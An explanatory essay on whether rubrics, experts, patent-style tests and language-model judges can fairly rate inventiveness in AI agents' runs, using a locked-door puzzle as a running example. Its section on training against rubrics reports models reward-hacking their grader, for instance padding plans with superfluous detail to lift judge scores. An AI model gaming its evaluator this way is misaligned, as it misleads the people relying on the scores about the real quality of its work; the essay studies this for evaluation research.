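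Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible by telling raters how to resolve it, for instance with a "maybe" option for cases where both yes and no are reasonable. Otherwise, they suggest collecting response sets, which may take raters more effort. They found that as few as 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

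Response sets also avoid a false compromise. If a rater considers both a 4 and a 1 defensible for the crate, depending on what the problem was, their average, 2.5, is wrong on either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly objects to settling disputes about values by compromise, because being in the middle is not evidence for a position.

### What a rubric for invention can aim for

Correctness is a realistic aim for some questions but not others. The question "Does this reference set contain the same method?" has a right answer once the evaluator specifies the set and the level of description, even if finding the answer takes a long search. "Would the method still work with a new code?" also has a right answer. If raters disagree about either question, at least one of them is wrong, and more evidence can show who is wrong.

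Evaluators can also check these answers in ways that don't rely on raters agreeing. Douglas calls a result *convergent* when several independent methods produce it, and *manipulable* when people can reliably use it to do something else. The judgment that agent B understood the light is convergent if raters reach it, the agent's notes mention the pattern, and its search fails when the light is switched off. If the evaluator can then use that judgment to predict how the agent handles the next ten keypads, this supports the judgment's validity better than a dozen more raters would.

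Two people can accept every fact about run C and still disagree about how much credit the crate deserves, because they value improvisation differently. There may be a fact about inventiveness that would settle the matter, but nobody has shown how to check a rating against it. For this part of a rubric, the realistic aim is agreement among informed raters who have no stake in the result and apply values the evaluator has stated openly.

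Discussion can help make ratings more objective. Douglas calls this *interactive* objectivity, in which people argue with one another to find out why they disagree. The philosopher Helen Longino, whom both Douglas and the encyclopedia discuss, adds conditions for such discussion, including that participants respond to criticism and share intellectual authority equally. A panel that defers to its most senior member would not meet these conditions. It makes sense for raters to score alone before they argue, so that the evaluator can measure their reliability.

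Ian Hacking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends dropping the word "objective" and asking only whether people have controlled specific sources of error. Inkeri Koskinen keeps the word but uses it to mean guarding against errors caused by human failings, such as illusions and collective biases. Either approach suits a rubric. An evaluator who reports that the raters worked separately, didn't know which company had built the agent and had searched a named collection for earlier examples tells readers far more than one who calls the ratings objective. If the raters still give the crate both a 4 and a 1, the evaluator should publish both ratings and explain the reading of the task behind each.

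## Whether criteria can be written before the invention is seen

Raters who agree about what the task was still need criteria for the rating itself, and evaluators usually write those criteria before anyone has seen the run. This works well for ordinary tasks, but it runs into trouble with inventions, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

- A rubric fixes its criteria before raters see the work.
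- A criterion that raters can apply without judgement has to name specific features.
- An invented approach may owe its merit to features that nobody anticipated.

If all three claims are true, a rater who looks only for the named features will miss the merit, and a rater who wants to credit it has to use judgement. Suppose the evaluator in the locked-door example wrote a rubric the week before the runs that gave points for testing the light, keeping track of the counts and entering few codes. The agent in run B would score well on all three. The agent in run C, which got past the door with a crate, would earn points only for entering few codes.

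### What graders do when a merit isn't on the list

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a similar case about university work that has no single best answer, such as essays and designs. Teachers often grade such work with an analytic rubric that students have seen in advance. Sadler describes teachers who find a piece of work brilliant although it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sometimes the teacher can explain the mismatch by a quality that wasn't on the rubric but turned out to be crucial, which Sadler calls an emergent criterion.

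One problem is that any list of criteria is a small sample of the possible ones. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while Sadler collected more than 50 and the list was still incomplete. Longer lists don't solve the problem, because qualities can matter in combination. Six criteria can form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and scoring each criterion separately misses all of them. Run C, for example, is interesting because the agent moved a crate and gave up on a keypad at once, though each action is ordinary by itself. Sadler also thinks that some criteria can't be put into words.

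His evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. But he suggests a useful test. A list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or make up an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a poor one that does well on all of them. Anyone who considers the crate outstanding will conclude that the three-point rubric above fails this test.

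A teacher who notices an emergent criterion may want to use it, but doing so would break what Sadler calls an implicit contract with students that only the preset criteria will count. Many teachers decide what overall grade the work deserves and then adjust the separate scores until they add up to it. If a rater did this with an agent's run, the separate scores would have played no part in deciding the overall rating.

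### Adding the criterion afterwards

The obvious remedy is to change the rubric after seeing the runs. Agents don't study for a test as students do, so the implicit contract matters less, at least if the developers haven't trained the agent on the rubric. The evaluator could add a row for "finds an unplanned use for an object" and score all four runs again.

An evaluator can make almost any run rank first this way. A row for unplanned uses favours the crate, while a row for reaching the far side in the fewest actions favours the lucky guess. An evaluator who already has a favourite can usually find a criterion that suits it, perhaps without noticing.

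An evaluator can use a first batch of runs to look for missing criteria, then freeze the rubric and score only a second batch. This prevents the evaluator from tailoring the criteria to the scored runs. But the frozen rubric may still have no criterion for a new kind of invention that first appears in the second batch.

### Criteria that name a test instead of a feature

The argument's second claim, that judgement-free criteria must name specific features, is false as it stands. The criterion "The method opens a door with a new eight-digit code in under 100 entries" takes no judgement to apply and names no feature of the method. The digit-by-digit search would pass, and so would any other method that stayed under the limit, including one nobody has thought of yet.

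Sadler accepts that criteria can be written in advance for one kind of task, which he sets aside. A student designs a strategy for solving a class of problems, and the teacher measures how well it works, how efficient it is and how it copes with difficult cases. If nothing else about the strategy matters, he says, these criteria fully define "quality". Getting past a locked door looks a lot like a task of that kind, so this exception may be the best reply to his argument.

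Criteria that measure what an approach achieves can be written without foreseeing the method, but the evaluator still has to foresee which of its effects will matter. Like other result-based scores, these criteria are only as good as the assumption that no other effect matters. If the most valuable thing about run C was that it revealed a fault in the game's physics, a test of how many doors the agent opens won't detect it.

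Anchor examples, which are sample runs with agreed ratings, also avoid naming features, but raters need judgement to use them. A rater who has seen the crate run rated 4 must still decide whether climbing on a crate to reach an air vent is the same sort of idea. How far an example can guide that decision depends partly on what kind of word "inventive" is.

### Is "inventive" like "intelligent" or like "graceful"?

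The philosopher Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that conditions don't govern words like "graceful" and "delicate" in the way they govern most others. "Square" has a strict definition. Although "intelligent" doesn't, being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and nobody can reasonably deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent.

"Delicate" is different, because no description in non-aesthetic terms guarantees that something is delicate. Someone could tell you that a vase is pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, and you would still have to look at it to know whether it was delicate or insipid. The same pale colour may improve one painting and spoil another. Sibley allows that a description can rule such words out. For example, a painting that consists only of a few pale blue and grey bars can't be garish.

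If "inventive" works like "delicate", even a very long rubric could only show that a run is not inventive. Some existing rubrics do use words of this type. The University of South Florida's, for example, uses "elegant", which is one of Sibley's examples of an aesthetic word.

But Sibley seems to put "inventive" in the other group. He mentions it in passing, with "ingenious" and "acute", as a word people use to support the claim that someone is intelligent. For words like "intelligent", he says, we may have to give up on stating rules and rely on precedents. A precedent still comes with reasons, so a rater who says "this run was inventive because the agent questioned what the task was" has to take the same reason seriously in the next run. This is a good defence of anchor examples, provided that evaluators record the reason for each rating.

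Sibley was thinking of people, so his classification may not fit a single run neatly. By his test, a word of the same type as "intelligent" needs features that count only in its favour. "Found a use for an object that nobody had planned" probably qualifies. "Worked systematically" doesn't, since it is part of what makes run B clever and run A dull. "Used few actions" doesn't either, because the lucky guess in run D also used few actions. The word may well be a mixture of the two types, in which case precedents will help with some disagreements and not others.

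Sibley also imagines a man without taste who works out rules for when people call things delicate. He often says the right thing, but a slight change in an object can ruin his calculations. A rubric built from features that accompanied past inventions has the same weakness.

### Economy, generality and Copernicus

Evaluators can also prepare for unforeseen approaches by writing general criteria. An evaluator who can't imagine the crate trick can still ask whether an approach is efficient and whether it would work elsewhere. Scientists choose between theories in a similar way. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. None of them is specific to a particular theory, so scientists can apply them to new theories as they are proposed.

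Kuhn thought these criteria were vital, but he also thought scientists who shared all five could reasonably disagree, partly because each criterion is imprecise. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, since it needed only one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements. But astronomers used these systems to calculate where a planet would be on a given night, and that took no less work with Copernicus's.

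"Generality" is just as hard to judge in the locked-door example. The digit-by-digit search needs a light and the crate trick needs a crate, so which approach is more general depends on which doors the rater has in mind.

The criteria can also conflict. The physics accepted in Copernicus's time required a stationary earth, so consistency favoured Ptolemy's theory, while simplicity, in one sense, favoured Copernicus's. Some philosophers doubt that any rule can combine such criteria satisfactorily. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017) explain in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* that Samir Okasha adapted a theorem about voting to this problem. If each criterion only ranks the theories, no rule that meets certain desirable conditions can combine those rankings into a single overall one.

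In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) avoids this result by having scientists grade each theory on each criterion, from Excellent down to Poor, instead of ranking the theories. He prefers a rule called Majority Judgment, which takes the middle grade. In his example, Ptolemy gets Good, Good and Fair, and Copernicus gets Very Good, Good and Bad. The middle grade is Good for both, and Ptolemy wins the tie because his other grades are closer together. Someone still has to assign the grades and choose the weights, and Copernicus wins if simplicity counts double.

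Taking the median of a run's grades limits the effect of one mistaken grade, but it may be a poor rule for inventions. A run with one Excellent and two Fairs gets a Fair overall, however extraordinary its one strength, and ranks below a run with two Goods and a Poor. Sadler wanted graders to be free to let one outstanding quality outweigh several weaknesses.

When several raters score on several criteria, the result can also depend on the order in which their grades are combined. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three criteria and two theories. One theory wins if each scientist's grades are combined first, and the other wins if the grades on each criterion are combined first.

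*HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), a commentary for a University of Pittsburgh seminar, criticises Kuhn for relabelling the criteria as "values", as if scientists could simply choose them. Scientists have a better reason to care about consistency, because an inconsistent theory can't be true. Accurate predictions are also a sign of truth, but simplicity is harder to defend. The commentary adds that members of a cult could share a stable set of values and argue carefully about doctrine, so shared values and careful argument can't be what makes science successful.

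The same reasoning applies to a rubric. If evaluators rate generality to predict how the agent will do on new problems, they can test which reading of "general" predicts best. They can specify a collection of doors, some with crates and some without, and try both methods on them instead of arguing about what the word means. This won't help with novelty if evaluators value it for its own sake, because a novelty rating then isn't meant to predict anything.

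### How patent examiners judge inventions

Patent offices routinely judge inventions by criteria that lawmakers wrote long before anyone thought of those inventions. Patent examination is therefore a good test of the argument that criteria can't be written in advance for merits nobody foresaw.

In European law a patentable invention must involve an *inventive step*. American law has a similar requirement, non-obviousness, which Simonton wanted psychologists to borrow. *D. Inventive step*, part of the European Patent Office's digest of its case law, defines the European requirement as being "not obvious to a person skilled in the art", considering the state of the art. This person is an imaginary practitioner who has ordinary ability and knows what is already public in the field but has no talent for invention. The examiner therefore asks what would have been obvious to that person, not whether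 the invention surprises the examiner.

To make these decisions more objective, the office uses what it calls the *problem-solution approach*. EPO's *Chapter VII*, from its guidelines for examiners, sets out three stages:

1. Find the *closest prior art*, the earlier work that would have been the most promising starting point for the invention.
2. Work out the *objective technical problem*, which is roughly what someone starting from that earlier work would have needed to solve.
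3. Decide whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person who started there and faced that problem.

At the third stage, the EPO requires examiners to show that the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not just that they *could* have, because something in the earlier work, even an implicit hint, gave a reason to expect an improvement. A long series of steps is still obvious if the problem leads the skilled person through them and each step is obvious in turn.

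For run B, the closest prior art is probably a code-breaking game in which players learn how many digits are right. The remaining problem is to use the same kind of feedback on a keypad, which a competent player would do. The approach is therefore obvious, however well the agent carried it out.

The result for run C depends on the starting point. If the starting point is other methods of finding codes, nothing in them would have led the skilled person to the crate, so using it was inventive. If it is the old video-game trick of wedging objects against doors, the loose crates would have been enough to suggest the trick, so using one was obvious. The EPO tells examiners to look first for earlier work with a similar purpose, but raters already disagree about whether the purpose was to find the code or to get past the door. The procedure shows where they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

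Hindsight is a constant danger in this kind of judgement, because people who already know an idea can often invent a series of easy steps that leads to it. The EPO warns examiners about this, and points out that even the documents they compare with the invention were found by someone who already knew what it was. A rater who has watched run C will search for tricks with crates and doors, though before the run they would have searched for ways to crack a code.

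According to the EPO case-law digest, examiners avoid hindsight if they apply the problem-solution approach correctly. *A Plea for Less Hindsight in the Inventive Step Test* (2023) is more critical, describing a discrepancy between the principle of avoiding hindsight and the EPO's belief that an objective assessment needs some. Some hindsight may be unavoidable, because an examiner can't choose the most promising starting point for an invention without knowing what the invention is.

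The guidelines explain in detail how examiners should decide, but this does not show that two examiners would reach the same verdict. Measuring that would take independent decisions on the same applications. The indirect evidence is not very reassuring. The digest reports that many appeal decisions warn against hindsight, which suggests that the problem is persistent. The Unified Patent Court, which hears disputes over European patents, also uses a "holistic" approach that, according to Managing IP's *Inventive step at the UPC*, differs significantly from the patent office's, particularly in how it formulates the problem. The court and the patent office could therefore ask different questions about the same invention.

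Patent law is a partial counterexample to the claim that criteria can't be written before the invention is seen. Examiners don't need a list of merits, because they compare each invention with what came before it. The European Patent Office also tells them to hesitate before calling an invention obvious if it has a new and surprising technical advantage, which nobody has to name in advance. But examiners use a great deal of judgement at every stage, so the procedure organises their judgement without replacing it.

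Examiners also have an easier question and more help than most raters. They decide only whether an invention meets the required standard, whereas raters using a rubric may have to distinguish four or five levels. Applicants can argue back, and the rules change in response to difficult cases more often than most rubrics do. *EPO guidelines for examination*, by the patent attorney firm Murgitroyd, notes that the office revises its guidelines every year and that the April 2026 edition incorporates two landmark rulings.

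### When models train on the rubric

Even a good rubric may lose its value once developers train models on it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn high rewards more likely. For open-ended tasks, developers now often have a judge model check each answer against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria satisfied / total weight of all the criteria

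Training a model against criteria written in advance can improve its work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the open model Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A copy of the original model graded the plans using ten criteria specific to each research goal and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. Machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

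The study also tested whether specific or general criteria were more useful for training. As graded by Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the rubric items before training. Training raised this to 20.9% with only the general guidelines, 19.8% with only the specific criteria, and 29.7% with both. General criteria therefore seem to add something that specific criteria lack, at least when the final grader also uses both.

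Goel and colleagues had other models extract the specific criteria from finished research papers, so the criteria came after the inventions. For example, one goal was to design a system that improves the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. One rubric item required the system to decide when to stop by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. A plan with a different but equally good stopping rule could lose that point. Experts rated 84% of all the items as at least necessary for a good plan. Goel and colleagues leave judgements about scientific novelty to people.

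In the same study, the model began to exploit its grader after about 120 training steps. The grader's scores kept rising, but the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4 stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The experts still found its plans more complicated and judged them the more feasible only 36.4% of the time.

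A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In an experiment with medical prompts, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a strong judge during training, then had three leading models compare the trained model with the original. When judging with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When judging overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The same class of judge gave both verdicts, so the rubric most likely left out important faults. Because the judges were models, the result doesn't show what doctors would have preferred. But it suggests that a rubric can omit unforeseen faults as well as unforeseen merits, and a rater who follows it will miss them.

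Researchers are working on several defences. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model known biases to see when a model in training began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. Every 20 steps, it also checks how far the training judge's scores have drifted from a stronger judge's. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

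None of these rubrics scored inventiveness, but one that did could be gamed in the same way. Suppose a published rubric awards points for experimenting before choosing a method. In run B, experimenting first is a good sign because the agent did it unprompted and used what it learned. But an agent trained on the rubric might start every run with six experiments, even in rooms where there was nothing to find out, and raters could no longer learn much from them.

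Some criteria are easier to game than others. An agent can easily learn to write that it is questioning its assumptions, so points for such statements would soon mean very little. A method that still works on a door with a new code is much harder to fake, because an agent that reliably found such methods would have learned something useful. But meeting this criterion is little evidence that the method was inventive.

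## How well experts judge novelty

An evaluator who doubts that criteria written in advance will fit an invention can instead ask experts in the field to judge it. Psychologists have done this since 1982, when Teresa Amabile introduced the *Consensual Assessment Technique*, in which judges rate how creative each piece of work is, using their own understanding of creativity.

*A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarises Amabile's guidelines for judging creativity. The task must be open-ended and produce something people can judge, such as a story or a collage. The judges need experience in the field. They work independently, see the pieces in random order, and compare them with one another rather than with an outside standard. Amabile also recommends rating qualities such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal separately, to help show whether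 the judges used "creative" to mean "well made".

Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, writes that Amabile justified the technique partly by arguing that nobody could truly understand creativity without its social context. In practice, poets, editors and critics decide which poems count as creative, and a panel of them does the same on a small scale. Researchers also don't have to commit to any one theory of creativity, according to *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, a study of jazz improvisers. Hundreds of studies have used the technique. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, report that it is considered a "gold standard", but that specific choices of procedure affect its reliability.

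Scores for the locked door would depend heavily on who judges them, because the puzzle has no obvious experts. A locksmith, a puzzle champion and a keen video-game player would each know different earlier tricks. Scores would also depend on which runs are judged together. The crate in run C stands out next to runs A, B and D, but the same judges might call it ordinary in a batch of 20 runs that all used a crate. An evaluator therefore can't compare scores from different batches unless some runs appear in both.

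### How closely experts agree

Published reliabilities are often high. In *Are children really more creative than adults?*, five experienced raters scored drawings and short written answers, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.789 and 0.980. But these values describe the reliability of the panel's average score, which is higher than that of a single rater. An alpha of 0.789 for five raters corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.43 for one under the Spearman–Brown formula, so an evaluator who hires one expert will get less reliable scores than the panel's.

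Experts may also agree less about originality than about other qualities. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, three expert-level players rated solutions to chess problems on six qualities. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was lowest for originality (0.627). It was 0.897 for correctness and 0.741 for whether a solution violated heuristics, the rules of thumb that players normally follow.

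The researchers suggest that originality is hard to judge when raters must allow for the solver's skill and experience. The players may have been trying to rate P-creativity without knowing what the solver already knew. Raters of agents face the same difficulty, and a chess problem is closer to an agent's task than a poem is, so 0.627 may be a better guide to what they can expect than the higher figures.

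Using non-experts in place of experts is cheaper but risky. When 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the same 205 poems for creativity, the non-experts disagreed with one another and with the experts. The gap was smaller for short stories, where expert and non-expert ratings correlated at 0.71.

Training may help non-experts agree with one another. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students who had 20 hours of training rated drawings for creativity with a reliability of 0.92, although experts might have rated the drawings differently.

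Experts can agree that an approach is new and all be wrong, because whether it is new is a question of fact. Agreement is stronger evidence when the experts' opinion defines the quality they are judging. If a creative poem is simply one that poets find creative, for example, agreement among poets is nearly all the proof there could be.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested expert agreement on a much larger scale in 2014 and 2021, each time sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

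| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

Cohen's kappa for the 2021 decisions works out at 0.34. The organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and the committees hadn't really disagreed. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or close earlier work that made the paper less novel.

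The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 the first set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the second set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. The committees were also judging how many people would be interested, not just quality. Even so, an evaluator who wants raters to identify a few brilliant runs should expect less agreement than one who wants them to reject poor ones.

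For the 2014 papers, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the opinion shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). About half of the variation that remained after correcting for harshness came from reviewers' individual opinions.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two panels of three such reviewers. The actual correlation between committees was lower, at 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

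The 2014 reviewers also answered a question closer to novelty: whether the paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. The committees' answers correlated at only 0.27. Part of the drop may be due to the format, since the question allowed only two answers while the quality scale had ten points. The question also mixes originality with influence, which reviewers can't observe in advance.

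Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, quality scores had no significant correlation with citations, and the impact answers had a small one (0.16). Among the rejected papers they could trace, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because citations are a rough measure of merit and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

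They also argue against pursuing consistency for its own sake. It may be better for committees to make different mistakes, because a mistake they all share would shut out the same kind of paper every time. This matters particularly for unusual work, which may need only one committee to recognize its value.

### AI ideas that looked more novel

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to rate novelty directly. Each of 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) wrote a research idea, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Then 79 researchers, including 24 of the writers, wrote 298 reviews of the ideas without knowing which came from the agent.

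The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. When one of the study's authors chose the best AI ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81.

The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, but reviewers couldn't notice the repetition because each saw only a handful of the ideas.

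The reviewers also often disagreed. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.0% for reviewers at NeurIPS 2021. The difference in average novelty can still be real, because each kind of idea received more than 100 reviews. A single idea's score is much less reliable, because it comes from only two to four reviews.

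The study's reviewers also seem to have rewarded novelty, despite the common worry that reviewers are cautious and mark down novel work. An idea's overall score had a correlation of 0.725 with its novelty score and only 0.097 with its feasibility score. The raters in *Are children really more creative than adults?* likewise based their creativity ratings more on novelty than on effectiveness.

But these correlations depend on the reviewers' own judgments of novelty. A reviewer who dislikes a strange idea might also score it low for novelty, and the correlation would look just as strong. Researchers would need a separate measure of novelty to find out whether reviewers penalise unfamiliar work. Reviewers may also be more cautious when deciding how to spend grant money than when scoring ideas for a study.

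### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked. They assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

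| Average rating (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead. The human ideas scored slightly higher afterwards, but with so few projects the difference wasn't statistically significant.

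Lower effectiveness ratings are understandable once there are results, but the AI ideas' novelty ratings also fell, even though the methods hadn't changed. Stricter reviewing is an unlikely cause, since the human ideas kept their average novelty rating. A more likely explanation is that a proposal leaves room for imagination. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work. They also gave credit for ambitious plans, such as having native speakers judge a model's answers, which the person carrying out the idea replaced with ratings by a language model. Six AI ideas had a planned human study replaced in this way, although excluding those ideas didn't change the main result.

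There is no sign that a high novelty rating for an untried proposal predicted a high one for the finished work. The two ratings had practically no correlation (−0.02 for the AI ideas and −0.08 for the human ones). However, the samples are small enough that the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4, and ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything.

Raters of an agent's run are in a better position because they can see what the agent did, unless they read only its summary.

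### When reviewers see only the write-up

Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) show in *CODESCIENTIST* how much a summary can leave out. Their system proposes ideas based on published papers, writes and runs code to test them, and reports the results. It claimed 19 discoveries from 50 ideas selected by a researcher.

Three outside researchers read the system's papers on 19 discoveries. For each one, at least two of them thought the discovery was at least incrementally novel. Six discoveries failed because the reviewers considered them unsound. One of the study's authors then read the code, repeated the experiments with more data, and rejected another seven, which left six.

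One of the rejected discoveries was an agent that built a graph of its surroundings, checked it for mistakes and supposedly used it to beat a simpler agent. All three reviewers rated this as novel, but the code showed that neither agent ever used the graph and that both picked their actions at random. The reviewers had therefore rated the novelty of a method that the system never tested. Two of the three also saw some novelty in an agent that, according to the internal reviewer, partly reinvented a Markov model, a standard statistical tool.

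"Incrementally novel" is a low standard, and the reviewers might have disagreed more about a higher one. The final check also relied on one person's judgement. But reading the code settled whether the agent used the graph, and a larger panel could not have settled that from the paper.

### Graders who had worked on the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a *shadow evaluation* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's original authors to grade the agent's work as a conference submission. These judges knew far more about the question than an ordinary reviewer would.

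They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether developers can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights. The second paper's question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access.

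| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Originality was each paper's highest score, or tied for highest, but the graders still criticized their novelty. David Africa, who graded the paper on personality, thought the method seemed new but relied mainly on earlier work, and that the agent had chosen its traits without a good reason. Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, found nothing new except that the agent had run established methods on more datasets. He also objected that the agent had concluded that no warning signal could work after a few had failed.

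The agents started well. They did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own initial ones. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for at least 36 hours but settled on a method after five. The other dismissed six approaches within 14 hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second attempt at the alarm, by GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had many of the same faults.

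Kirgis and colleagues attribute these failures partly to a lack of creative problem-solving, though some of the co-authors prefer to blame faulty reasoning or getting stuck on an early idea. Even with the full logs, the experts disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity.

The main strength of this design is the graders' expertise. Nguyen could tell that the agent's proposed alarm was either identical to one published method or part of another, depending on how he read the unclear description. He also knew from experience that the agent's warning signals don't work. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

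The same knowledge could also bias the graders. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approach to compare them with. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he wouldn't put in a review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be true, but an agent with a different approach to the question had no reason to make the same point. Similarly, the designer of the locked door expected players to find the code and might have trouble judging the crate fairly.

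This familiarity could lower or raise an originality score. A grader who has already tried an idea may find it obvious, as patent examiners can with hindsight, or may give it extra credit for resembling their own first thoughts. The graders are also co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team acknowledges these possible biases and has published the full reviews so that readers can check its interpretation.

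The reliability of the grades can't be calculated from only two papers with one written review each. The rejections are easier to trust than the originality scores because they rest partly on faults that other experts can check, such as claiming that no working signal exists because a few failed. Choosing between a 3 and a 2 for the first paper's originality is a finer judgement, and a second expert who hadn't worked on the question could easily have chosen differently.

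## How well language models judge novelty

Expert ratings are slow to collect. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a computer science professor took about five hours to compare 30 pairs of research ideas. The study also had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judge 308 ideas, three times each, for less than $15. An evaluator with thousands of runs to rate will be tempted to use a language model as the judge, and a developer who wants to train agents on the ratings has little choice but to do the same.

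### From prompt to rating

The evaluator writes a prompt that contains instructions, the work and usually a rubric. For the locked door, the prompt might explain the game, include the full record of run C and ask for a novelty rating from 0 to 4, with the reasons first and the number last. A program then extracts the number from the reply, which can introduce errors. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) brought together 78 sets of creativity tests in *AGC-Bench* and found that 23 of their 35 programs for reading judges' replies could record a zero when they failed to find a score, or take an unrelated number from the text as the score.

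A judge model can rate one run by itself or compare two. Judge models sometimes favour an item because of its position in the prompt, so careful evaluators present each pair in both orders. Sternlicht and colleagues asked three times in each order and chose the idea that won most of the six calls, counting an even split as a tie.

Repeated calls are useful because a language model's output is normally partly random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers to general prompts ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, while the least consistent did so only 40–50% of the time.

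The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, one version of Llama 70B gave both answers the same rating in over 40% of pairs, although GPT-4 had preferred one of them. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27%.

Girrbach and colleagues avoid the randomness by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is 7.4 every time. This raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points on tests of which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, but those tests were about the general quality of answers, not novelty.

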